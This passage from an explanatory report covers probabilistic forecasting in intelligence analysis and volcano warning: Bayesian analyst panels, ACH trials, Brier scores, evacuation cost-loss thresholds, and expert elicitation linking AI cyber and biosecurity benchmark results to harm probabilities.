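- Israel plans to attack one or more Arab states.
- Egypt plans to renounce its disengagement agreement with Israel.

Each analyst began with their own probabilities, usually with 70–95% on the first hypothesis. On the first day of each round, the analysts submitted any evidence they thought relevant, in one or two sentences per item. They rarely chose the same items. A coordinator sent everyone the combined list without saying who had contributed what. By the next day, each analyst had rated the items independently, and a separate calculation updated each analyst's probabilities. Schweitzer does not give the size of the panel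 or the exact interval between reports, but mentions trends "from month to month".

Schweitzer works through one item with two simplified hypotheses. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges that this statement would be 99% likely if Israel were planning the offensive and 80% likely if it were not:

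**(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.099 ÷ 0.819 = 0.12**

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.24, so the probability rises from 10% to 12%. If the minister made eleven such statements and the analyst counted each one as new evidence, the probability would rise to 54%.

None of the wars the panels considered broke out while the panels were reporting. Schweitzer says the calculations moved toward "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. As in Fisk's experiment, this is evidence for the method only if the method would also have responded to a real attack.

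Some analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted, mainly in the early reports, which showed each analyst's name beside the calculated probabilities. The organisers removed the names and gave analysts a separate chart where they could publish their hunches under their own names. Schweitzer says this almost entirely solved the problem.

### Dependent evidence and missing hypotheses

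Both projects tried to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Fisk's organisers merged different descriptions of the same event, and Schweitzer asked analysts to rate only one of any overlapping items. But two different events can also depend on each other.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* shows how this happens when a hypothesis is too broad. "No invasion" could mean that a large country is leaving its neighbour alone, or that it is threatening the neighbour without intending to invade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that troops move to the border before 90% of invasions, during 80% of threat campaigns and in 5% of calm periods. If threats make up a fifth of the cases without an invasion, troop movements have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of invasion. But if earlier propaganda and military alerts have already led the analyst to raise that share to 95%, the ratio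 falls to 1.2.

Listing threats as a separate hypothesis solves this problem, because the analyst can then rate the troop movements under each explanation, but it does not help with an explanation that nobody has thought of. Schweitzer acknowledged that the four Middle East hypotheses might overlap and did not cover every possibility, although the calculation assumed that exactly one was true. The hypotheses also concerned only what governments planned. If a border clash had grown into a war that nobody intended, the first hypothesis would have been correct, but the panel's readers would still have been badly misled.

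Some events also influence the adversary's decision instead of resulting from it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped the warning would make the Soviet Union less likely to send them, but an analyst might reason that he was more likely to give it if missiles were coming, and so raise their probability. For such events, Zlotnick advises analysts to imagine that the odds were even beforehand and judge directly what they would be afterwards. Those odds can then be used as the likelihood ratio, but to estimate them the analyst has to make the kind of overall judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

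### Doubtful sources

By 1962 agents and refugees had sent more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst might distrust the next report mainly because sending missiles seemed too reckless for the Soviet Union. The analyst's existing opinion would then determine how much the new evidence counted.

Zlotnick's reliability ratings were meant to cover only the source's record and similar facts, but he doubted that analysts could always keep the two judgements apart. His solution for the refugee reports was to have the analyst estimate how much more likely such reports were to appear if missiles were coming than if they were not, without judging whether the reports were true. Schweitzer's panel also worked without separate reliability ratings. Its analysts gave a doubtful report similar probabilities under every hypothesis, so it had little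 effect.

### What silence means

Reports usually describe changes, so a panel that rates only reports has nothing to rate when an expected event does not happen. Schweitzer's coordinator sometimes had the panel also rate how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would "occur (and be seen)". The second condition matters because gaps in collection or deliberate concealment can keep an event from being reported, which makes an absence of reports less reassuring.

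Fisk's analysts could list absences as separate events, such as no call-up of reservists and no increase in hostile propaganda. But a government planning a surprise attack might avoid calling up reservists and increasing propaganda for the same reason, to keep its plans secret. Treating the two absences as independent evidence would then make an attack seem less likely than the evidence warranted.

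Many slightly reassuring reports can also add up to near-certainty that no attack is coming. Suppose that each uneventful report is 90% as likely before an attack as it is otherwise. The table shows how far a run of such reports would lower a 10% initial probability of attack, and how far a strong warning, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would then raise it.

| Uneventful reports so far | Probability of attack | Probability after the strong warning |
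|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 69% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 44% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 21% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 3% |

These figures would be correct if the reports were independent and all concerned the same possible attack. But a panel that always asks about the next 30 days asks about a different period each time. A quiet January is good evidence that nobody was about to attack then, and much weaker evidence about June. Governments also change their minds, so Zlotnick wanted analysts either to estimate how fast each piece of evidence would lose its value or to review old evidence from time to time.

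Schweitzer's panel recalculated the probabilities each time from the original intuitive estimates, using only ratings of evidence from a fixed recent period, and occasionally updated the intuitive estimates too. This limits the drift toward "no war" but makes the result depend more on the analysts' intuition. The panel also replaced any rating of zero with a very small number, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

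### Why the method did not spread

The method was slow. Printing and preparing the charts took about two days, so readers received each Middle East report at least three days after the round began. Schweitzer admits that the full procedure was too cumbersome for a crisis, though a smaller panel and computers could have made it faster.

The method also suited only some of the agency's questions. Heuer's example is what would happen in Yugoslavia after its leader, Josip Broz Tito, died. Such a question has many possible answers and needs a written explanation, and Heuer expected the essay to remain the main form of intelligence estimate.

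The organisers depended on other analysts for the ratings, and Heuer says these analysts' first reactions ranged from scepticism to hostility. Most later said the work had been worthwhile. Colby's personal support had helped the organisers gain access, but he left the CIA in early 1976. Heuer's *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (1979) collected accounts of the Middle East project and other experiments, including an attempt to forecast events in Rhodesia.

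In a related experiment that began in 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency added percentages to some of its judgements, but did not require analysts to calculate them by Bayes' rule. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that most of the 128 readers who answered a survey liked the percentages. The practice probably lasted only a few years, and Marchio considers the departure of its main supporters one of the most important reasons it ended. A CIA employee who took a course in statistical methods at the time found no support for using them in political analysis.

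The Bayesian panels also had no successful warning to cite. Zlotnick had foreseen that a test on current events would usually show only how a method performs when no attack comes, because in most weeks nothing changes. If one monitored crisis in 20 led to an attack, researchers would need about 200 crises to observe ten attacks.

### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies in several countries have since promoted Heuer's matrix method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which does not require probabilities. Analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then add up only the inconsistent ratings. They treat the hypothesis with the lowest total as the most likely. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

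The scoring rule does not count evidence in favour of a hypothesis. A hypothesis that fits four items of evidence extremely well and strongly conflicts with a fifth can lose to one that barely fits any of the evidence and conflicts only mildly with one item. The rule also leaves out base rates.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use it, and let the other half work as they liked. The analysts judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

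| Average result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the probabilities for the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Error per probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of each clue's usefulness and its actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, but the third is too large for that. ACH helped the analysts recognise which clues were useful, but this didn't improve their probabilities. This fits Zlotnick's argument that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them, and ACH gives analysts a poor rule for combining evidence.

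The two groups' methods differed less than their instructions did. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. Of those without ACH training, 80% drew up a matrix similar to the one used in ACH, and most of those using ACH did not follow its rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The trial is therefore a better test of ACH training than of the method as Heuer designed it.

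Real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence about whether a gang member or a street artist had painted some graffiti. The evidence included words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The participants first said what probabilities they took these descriptions to mean, so the researchers could check whether their later judgements were consistent with their own interpretations. Participants who used ACH did no better than those who didn't on any of several tests of consistency. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence, as in the Michigan experiments. The participants were not trained analysts, and the experiment did not measure accuracy.

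Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment with two clues that were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information. People using ACH tended to count both as independent evidence, especially when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A matrix that gives every item its own row may encourage this mistake.

Heuer designed ACH mainly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a preferred explanation. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), law students given a criminal case showed no such bias with or without ACH, though those using ACH seem not to have applied it properly. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, compared different layouts of the same evidence. A matrix with the hypotheses in rows reduced the bias, but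 the usual ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, did not. In a second study, most of the Dutch military analysts they tested did not show the bias, and so had little to gain from a technique for removing it.

### Correcting and pooling the answers

In the trial with the four tribes, the researchers also corrected the analysts' probabilities afterwards. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. Subtracting five percentage points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set that adds up to 100%. This correction reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 percentage points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging in groups of three gave most of that benefit.

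These gains are less impressive when compared with two simple answers. The correct probabilities were about 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Ignoring all the information and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, about the same as a typical analyst's after correction. Ignoring only the 12 clues and repeating the tribes' population shares of 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% would have produced an average error of 9.5 points, almost as low as that of all 50 analysts' pooled answers, but would have picked the wrong tribe as the most likely. Pooling improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, whereas pooling random answers did not improve the ranking, so the analysts had learned something from the clues.

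A correction of this kind makes probabilities add up, but it can't reveal a missing hypothesis or show that two reports came from one source. Training may help with the reasoning itself. Karvetski and Mandel summarise an earlier study by Mandel in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53% always chose the alternative they had rated more probable, but 83% did after brief training in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams of the expected number of cases.

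## Scoring the probabilities and deciding when to act

Outside an experiment like the one with the four tribes, nobody knows the correct probability of an event. People can see only whether it happened, so judging forecasters requires a score that combines many forecasts.

### The Brier score

The most common measure is the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. For each forecast, the scorer counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference between the outcome and the stated probability. The score is the average:

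**Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²**

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In an invented example, a volcano erupts in two years out of ten. A panel gave a probability of 50% for three of the years, including both eruption years, and 10% for the other seven. The three years add 0.25 each and the seven add 0.01 each, for a total of 0.82. Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.082.

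That number means little without something to compare it with. The Brier skill score uses a baseline forecast:

**skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)**

The skill score is positive if the panel beat the baseline and negative if it did worse. A baseline of 20% every year, the true frequency, has a Brier score of 0.16, so the panel's skill against it is 0.49. Against a baseline of 50% every year, the same forecasts have a skill of 0.67.

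The Brier score combines two different abilities. Forecasters have good *calibration* if events to which they give 20% happen about 20% of the time. They have good *discrimination* if they give higher probabilities when the event is going to happen than when it is not. Someone who answered 20% every year in the example would have perfect calibration and no discrimination, and would be no help in deciding which year to leave. The score can be split accordingly:

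**Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error**

The uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. For the panel, the sum is 0.160 − 0.093 + 0.015 = 0.082.

### The Montserrat record

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the Montserrat committee's scenario probabilities with what happened. Of the 75 they describe as life-critical, 83%, or about 62, had a positive skill score against an "uninformed" baseline. They also report that no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size or intensity.

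Both authors had taken part in the assessments they scored. A large dome collapse is hard to miss, which limited the room for bias in recording outcomes. But someone still had to decide which scenarios were life-critical and how to score a forecast that lapsed early because of another event.

A bigger problem is that Aspinall and Wadge do not specify the baseline. For a single forecast, the skill score is positive whenever the panel's probability is closer to the outcome than the baseline's. If the baseline was 50%, a person who knew nothing about the volcano could have answered 10% every time and beaten the baseline whenever the event did not happen. If 83% of the life-critical events did not happen, that person would have matched the committee. A baseline taken from the volcano's record of explosions and collapses would have been much harder to beat.

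Counting the positive scores also doesn't show how large they were. Against a 50% baseline, a forecast of 40% for an event that does not happen improves the Brier score by only 0.09. A forecast of 5% for an event that does happen worsens it by 0.65, enough to cancel about seven of those improvements.

The 75 forecasts were not independent either. Successive year-long forecasts overlapped, so the same quiet spell or explosion could determine the outcome of forecasts from two meetings. Scenarios from one meeting also concerned the same dome, so if it stopped growing, many low probabilities would have scored well together. With 10 to 30 scenarios per assessment, 110 probabilities make up only about four to eleven full assessments. The record suggests the committee was not badly wrong, but it can't show whether the members did better than a simple extrapolation from the volcano's past.

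### Canadian intelligence forecasts

The record for intelligence analysts is larger. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote them between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts put a number beside each forecast, such as 1 out of 10 for "very unlikely", but they left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

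The Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Always stating the overall frequency would have scored 0.240, so the forecasts' skill relative to that baseline was about 0.69. Discrimination was very good, especially among senior analysts. Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult and important subjects. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and officials.

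Some forecasts were too vague to score. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome, and another group used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. Scoring the first group with partial outcomes raised the Brier score to 0.090, and counting the second group as forecasts of 50% raised it to 0.097. Neither change affects the general result.

The more serious limit for warning is that the forecast events were mostly not rare. An uncertainty of 0.240 means they happened in about 40% or 60% of cases. The analysts' scale also had no step between 0 and 10%, so they could not have expressed a 2% chance of war.

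Mandel and Barnes tried correcting the underconfidence by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. The typical calibration error fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasting records. The correction would also be dangerous when forecasting rare disasters, because it turns a 10% chance into zero.

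*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. Mandel and Barnes could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Few other agencies could make the same check, because most do not track their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

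A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), had the opposite result. It used 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly.

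These were individual answers to survey questions. Specialists wrote the Canadian forecasts about their own regions, and their managers reviewed the forecasts. Review and expertise may explain the difference, but the choice of questions may too, since analysts writing a report can avoid subjects they know little about. Friedman also summarises two smaller studies of American intelligence. In one, 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time. In the other, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

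### Machine-learned alerts at Whakaari

Researchers can test a computer model on past eruptions more fairly than a panel of experts, because they can leave an eruption out of the model's training data, whereas the experts already know about it. *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to test the alert tool trained on tremor at Whakaari. The tool looks for patterns in the last 48 hours of tremor that resemble those before earlier eruptions. One hundred decision trees, each trained on a different selection of the data, then vote on whether an eruption will follow within 48 hours.

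The researchers left out each of the five eruptive periods in turn, trained the tool on the rest and tested whether it would have warned of the omitted period. With 80 votes required for an alert, it anticipated four of the five periods, and five of the seven eruptions in them. It raised 58 alerts in nine years. Five contained eruptions, so 53 were false, although *Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* counts all 58 as false.

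| Votes needed for an alert | Alerts in nine years | Share of the time on alert | Share of alerts containing an eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 58 | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| 93 of 100 | 26 | 2.5% | 15% |

The stricter setting missed one more eruption. Even with 80 votes, most alerts were false, but the tool still discriminated well. Alerts were in force 8.5% of the time, and five of the seven eruptions happened during them, so eruptions were about 27 times as frequent during alerts as at other times.

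The average alert lasted about five days, which gives an eruption rate of about 1.8% a day. The monitoring group's estimate for the four weeks from 2 December 2019 was 8–14%, or about 0.3–0.5% a day. The tool's warning therefore gave a higher daily probability over a shorter period, and it would have come about 17 hours before the fatal eruption. But the tool missed the 2016 eruption, because the tremor before it was unlike the tremor before the others. Experts can also use gas readings and visual observations, which the tool does not include.

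The test differed from live forecasting because the tool could learn from eruptions that came after the one it was tested on. When Dempsey and colleagues trained it only on earlier data, it still anticipated the eruptions of October 2013 and December 2019 but missed that of August 2013. They also showed that a test without withheld data can mislead. A simple rule based on two features of the tremor, tuned on the whole record, caught six of the seven eruptions with only 12 alerts, but they expected the rule to do very poorly in future. When the team ran the original tool live from February 2020 to August 2021, no eruption occurred and it raised three alerts, all because of distant earthquakes.

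As at Whakaari, false alerts were frequent when *Predictability of Volcano Eruption* used daily earthquake counts to declare five-day alarms for Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion. The study found that the alarms had significant predictive skill, but more than 90% were false.

### Too few eruptions to judge a panel

Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance of an eruption every year for 20 years, and one eruption occurs. The probability of exactly one eruption is 27% if the true annual chance is 10%, and 38% if it is 5%. Two decades of forecasts would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the panel's figure was twice the true chance. Detecting such an error reliably would take roughly 180 independent years, by which time the panel's members, methods and instruments would all have changed.

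Observatories and agencies could learn more by also scoring forecasts of frequent events. A volcano panel could forecast whether next month's gas flux will exceed a certain level, or whether a pause in dome growth will end. These forecasts would soon show whether the members' ranges are too narrow. They would not prove that the same people can judge a rare eruption, and seed questions in the Classical Model have the same limitation. Researchers can also pool forecasts from many volcanoes if the panels define eruptions and forecast windows the same way.

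Another option is to judge how the experts reached their forecasts. Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide (RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, 2025) tested whether rigour predicts accuracy, using 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. Successful predictions tended to come from more rigorous work, but rigour was only weakly related to the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Assessments of "50–50" were less rigorous than successful predictions. A rigorous process is therefore some evidence of a good forecast, but judging the process is a poor substitute for scoring the forecast itself.

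Crises that end without an eruption can also be informative. Woo (2017), in *Stochastic Modelling of Past Volcanic Crises*, observes that interest in how likely an eruption had been usually fades once the danger has passed. Woo proposes using Bayesian networks to work out what might have caused a past episode to end in an eruption. This could improve the models, but it can't show whether the original probability was right, because the network's own probabilities also depend partly on judgement.

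### When a probability justifies acting

Even a perfectly calibrated 2% does not tell officials whether to evacuate. The cost-loss rule compares the expected results of the two choices. Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid if the event happened. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p, an expected loss of p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or:

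**act when p > C ÷ L**

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, applied the rule to evacuations. R is the economic cost of moving one person for the whole evacuation, V is the value placed on a life, and E is the share of evacuees whose lives the evacuation would save if the eruption came. With N residents, C is N × R and L is N × V × E. The number of residents cancels out:

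**act when p > R ÷ (V × E)**

In an invented example, evacuating a town of 10,000 people for three months costs $6,000 per person, officials value a life at $4 million, and an eruption reaching the town would kill 30% of those who stayed. Evacuation is justified if the probability of such an eruption during those three months exceeds 6,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3), or 0.5%. At a probability of 2%, the expected loss from staying is $240 million, four times the cost of leaving. In a more distant town where the eruption would kill only 5%, the threshold is 3%, so a 2% probability would not justify evacuation.

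In *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007), Marzocchi and Woo combined the rule with an eruption forecast for Vesuvius. They later extended the approach to Campi Flegrei. Laura Sandri and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1.43% for a six-month evacuation of Auckland, which lies on a volcanic field.

The rule can also lead to bad decisions when the forecast is poor, as Auckland shows. Nobody knows where in the field the next vent will open, and the event-tree model always gave at least half the weight to a general map of possible vents, even when earthquakes pointed to one place. Wild and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, explain that if the map treats every location alike, a 31% chance of an eruption anywhere in the field is enough to justify evacuating all of it. They gave earthquakes more weight as unrest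 increased and estimated how the danger falls with distance from the vent. They tested the new version on invented unrest scenarios and concluded that it needed more work before being used in a crisis.

The most disputed number in the formula is the value of a life. One method values a life at the average output per head over a working life. If planners also measure the cost of evacuation by lost output, the ratio of three months away to a 40-year working life is 0.25 ÷ 40, or about 0.6%. Dividing by the 30% death rate gives a threshold of 2.1%. The first town, at 2%, would then not evacuate, although nothing about the volcano has changed.

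Wild and colleagues also object that the formula leaves out distress and wider economic damage. The simple rule also omits the option of waiting. Another day of monitoring may settle the question, but it leaves less time to evacuate people. On Montserrat, the authorities had not used cost-benefit criteria by the time Aspinall and Wadge wrote.

The rule works properly only if p is the experts' honest estimate. New Zealand builds caution into the probability by using the 84th percentile. If officials then choose a low threshold to be safe, they count the same caution twice, and nobody can tell how cautious the final decision is.

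The Brier score also barely separates forecasts near thresholds this low. Forecasts of 0.5% and 3% lie on opposite sides of Auckland's threshold, but if no eruption follows, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.001. Even if one does, the scores are 0.99 and 0.94. The *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them better in that case, at −5.3 and −3.5. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% before an eruption, whereas someone who always says 0% can have an excellent Brier score for a rare event.

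### Words instead of numbers

Officials often receive a probability in words and have to guess the number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". President Kennedy took this as encouraging.

Verbal scales reduce such misunderstandings by giving each word a fixed range. The US intelligence standard, for example, uses "likely" for 55–80% and "very unlikely" for 5–20%. Analysts can then score verbal forecasts, as Mandel and Barnes did in their second study. But answering in words does not make people more careful, since Friedman found similar biases whether officials used words or numbers.

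The scales are least useful for rare disasters. The lowest range in the US standard, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%. An eruption probability could rise from 1% to 4%, crossing Auckland's threshold, without changing the wording. For such events, officials need the number, or at least a scale with much finer steps at the bottom.

In the same issue of the RIEAS journal, Jeremy Levin argues that a numerical probability can mislead when there are few data and few past cases. Levin recommends that analysts map out their arguments and state how certain they are of the conclusion. A map could help colleagues find a weak step, but officials still could not compare the stated certainty with a cost-loss threshold.

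### Do false alarms destroy trust?

If officials evacuate whenever the probability passes 2%, as many as 98% of their evacuations may prove unnecessary. The policy is still justified under the cost-loss rule because the rare necessary evacuation saves so many lives, but the rule assumes that people will keep leaving after unnecessary ones.

Dempsey and colleagues write that missed eruptions and excessive false alarms erode public trust, but they did not measure either effect. The cases from volcanology and intelligence are suggestive at best. The distrust on Guadeloupe may have come as much from the scientists' public quarrel as from the evacuation, and Elazar lost credibility in 1973 with Israeli officers who had already doubted the danger. Neither case shows what would have happened if the same alarm had come with a modest probability and a clear explanation.

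Officials can at least include the possible loss of trust in the calculation. If T is the cost of a false alarm to future warnings, acting costs C plus T × (1 − p), and the rule becomes:

**act when p > (C + T) ÷ (L + T)**

In the first town, C is $60 million and L is $12 billion. If a false alarm also did $60 million of damage to trust, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 1%, still below the 2% forecast. That damage would have to reach about $180 million, three times the cost of the evacuation, to change the decision.

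Telling people in advance how often to expect false alarms may also limit the damage those alarms do. Judging by its record, the Whakaari tool set at 80 votes would be on alert for about a month a year, and an eruption would occur during roughly one alert in twelve. Tour operators who had agreed to close the island on those terms would have less reason to treat the first alert without an eruption as a failure.

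## How experts have tied AI harm probabilities to evaluation results

There are still too few recorded cases of serious harm from AI to score forecasts of it the way researchers scored the alerts at Whakaari. Researchers have instead asked experts how likely a harm would be if a model achieved a certain result in an evaluation. Officials could use the answers when a real result arrives. The researchers returned to the same people with a real result in only one of the studies below.

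### The SaferAI pilot

In March 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a pilot study on cyberattacks, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In its scenario, a criminal group tricks employees of a large American company with carefully targeted messages, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The researchers divided this scenario into six parts: the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, three steps the attackers must complete, and the damage from a successful attack. The pilot covered only one part, the probability that the group manages to develop and deploy the malware.

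The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks. Each task has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five tasks with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the chance that a group would succeed with the malware if that task was the hardest its model could solve. The researchers told them that the chance without a language model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

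Seven experts answered for every task, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. The experts wrote down their own estimates, discussed them for five minutes in one of two groups, and then revised them. One expert's estimate for the first task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

The table shows each group's average revised estimate for four of the tasks. By the fourth task, Group A had three experts and Group B had two.

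| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Finding a flaw in a network program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Getting around restrictions on input | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Exploiting a flaw in how a program loads data | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Across both groups, Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited skills, so such a model would help them a great deal. Group B doubted that success in tidy exercises is good evidence about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. Discussion within each group may have widened the split, so the five experts' views are closer to two independent opinions than five.

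The disagreement matters because expected damage is the product of all six parts. If the other five stayed the same, Group B's 33% would mean about a third more expected damage than the 25% baseline, and Group A's 58% would mean more than twice as much. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The workshop collected answers only once, but the researchers fitted a curve to them so that others could read off a rough probability from a future model's score.

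### From one step to a whole attack

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues extended the approach to every part of a scenario. They first estimate the risk without AI, mostly from past incidents, and have a specialist review the figures. To test whether the review would catch errors, they gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, including three they had deliberately falsified. The reviewer objected to all three.

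Next, they assign one benchmark to each part of the scenario that AI could change, avoiding benchmarks where the best models already score near the maximum. From each benchmark they pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each marking a level, and ask experts to estimate that part's value at each level. A model has reached a level if it solves that task more than nine times out of ten, solves the easier ones too, and mostly fails on harder ones.

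The values then go into a Bayesian network, which calculates the total risk for a year. In a simplified, invented example, ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected total is ten successful attacks and $20 million of damage. A new model's benchmark scores then correspond to 30 attempts per group and an 8% success rate. Together, these two moderate increases raise the expected damage to $48 million.

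To obtain the values, the researchers use the IDEA protocol, as they did in the pilot. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates and reasons. They do not have to agree. The purpose is to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert keeps or revises the first estimate.
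4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Each estimate has four parts: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two. Experts state their confidence because people mean different things by "lowest" and "highest", as the volcano experts in New Zealand did. If two experts both give a range of 20–50%, but one is 60% confident in it and the other 90%, the analyst fits a wider distribution to the first expert's answer.

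Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and uses that expert's values for every step. An expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others, so mixing answers from different experts would make extreme totals look rarer than the experts think they are.

With this method, an analyst can update the results for a new model by looking up the values for its scores and rerunning the network, without asking the experts again. But the experts' view of what each score means stays the same, so the results can go out of date if defences improve or attackers change their tactics. Asking the experts to revise their judgments could take each of them up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

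Partly for this reason, Murray and colleagues have tried using a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. When they gave it two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which suggests the estimates are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate. Its estimate of how much a model able to solve all of Cybench would help attackers was also much lower than the human experts' estimate. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to a set of cyberattack scenarios and further compares human and simulated experts.

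The researchers want to check their models by publishing predictions before controlled trials. They also note that real events could contradict one of their scenarios, which implies a substantial increase in a certain kind of ransomware attack once models reach top scores on BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. Security firms should be able to detect an increase that large, but it would be hard to prove that AI caused it, because models and attacks are both changing quickly.

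### Biological risk, and a result that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a larger survey, conducted in 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI models could do in tests during the first three months of 2026.

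The median expert gave a probability of 0.3% for the year. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to diagnose and fix problems in laboratory experiments. If a single forecaster gave both figures, the result would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.

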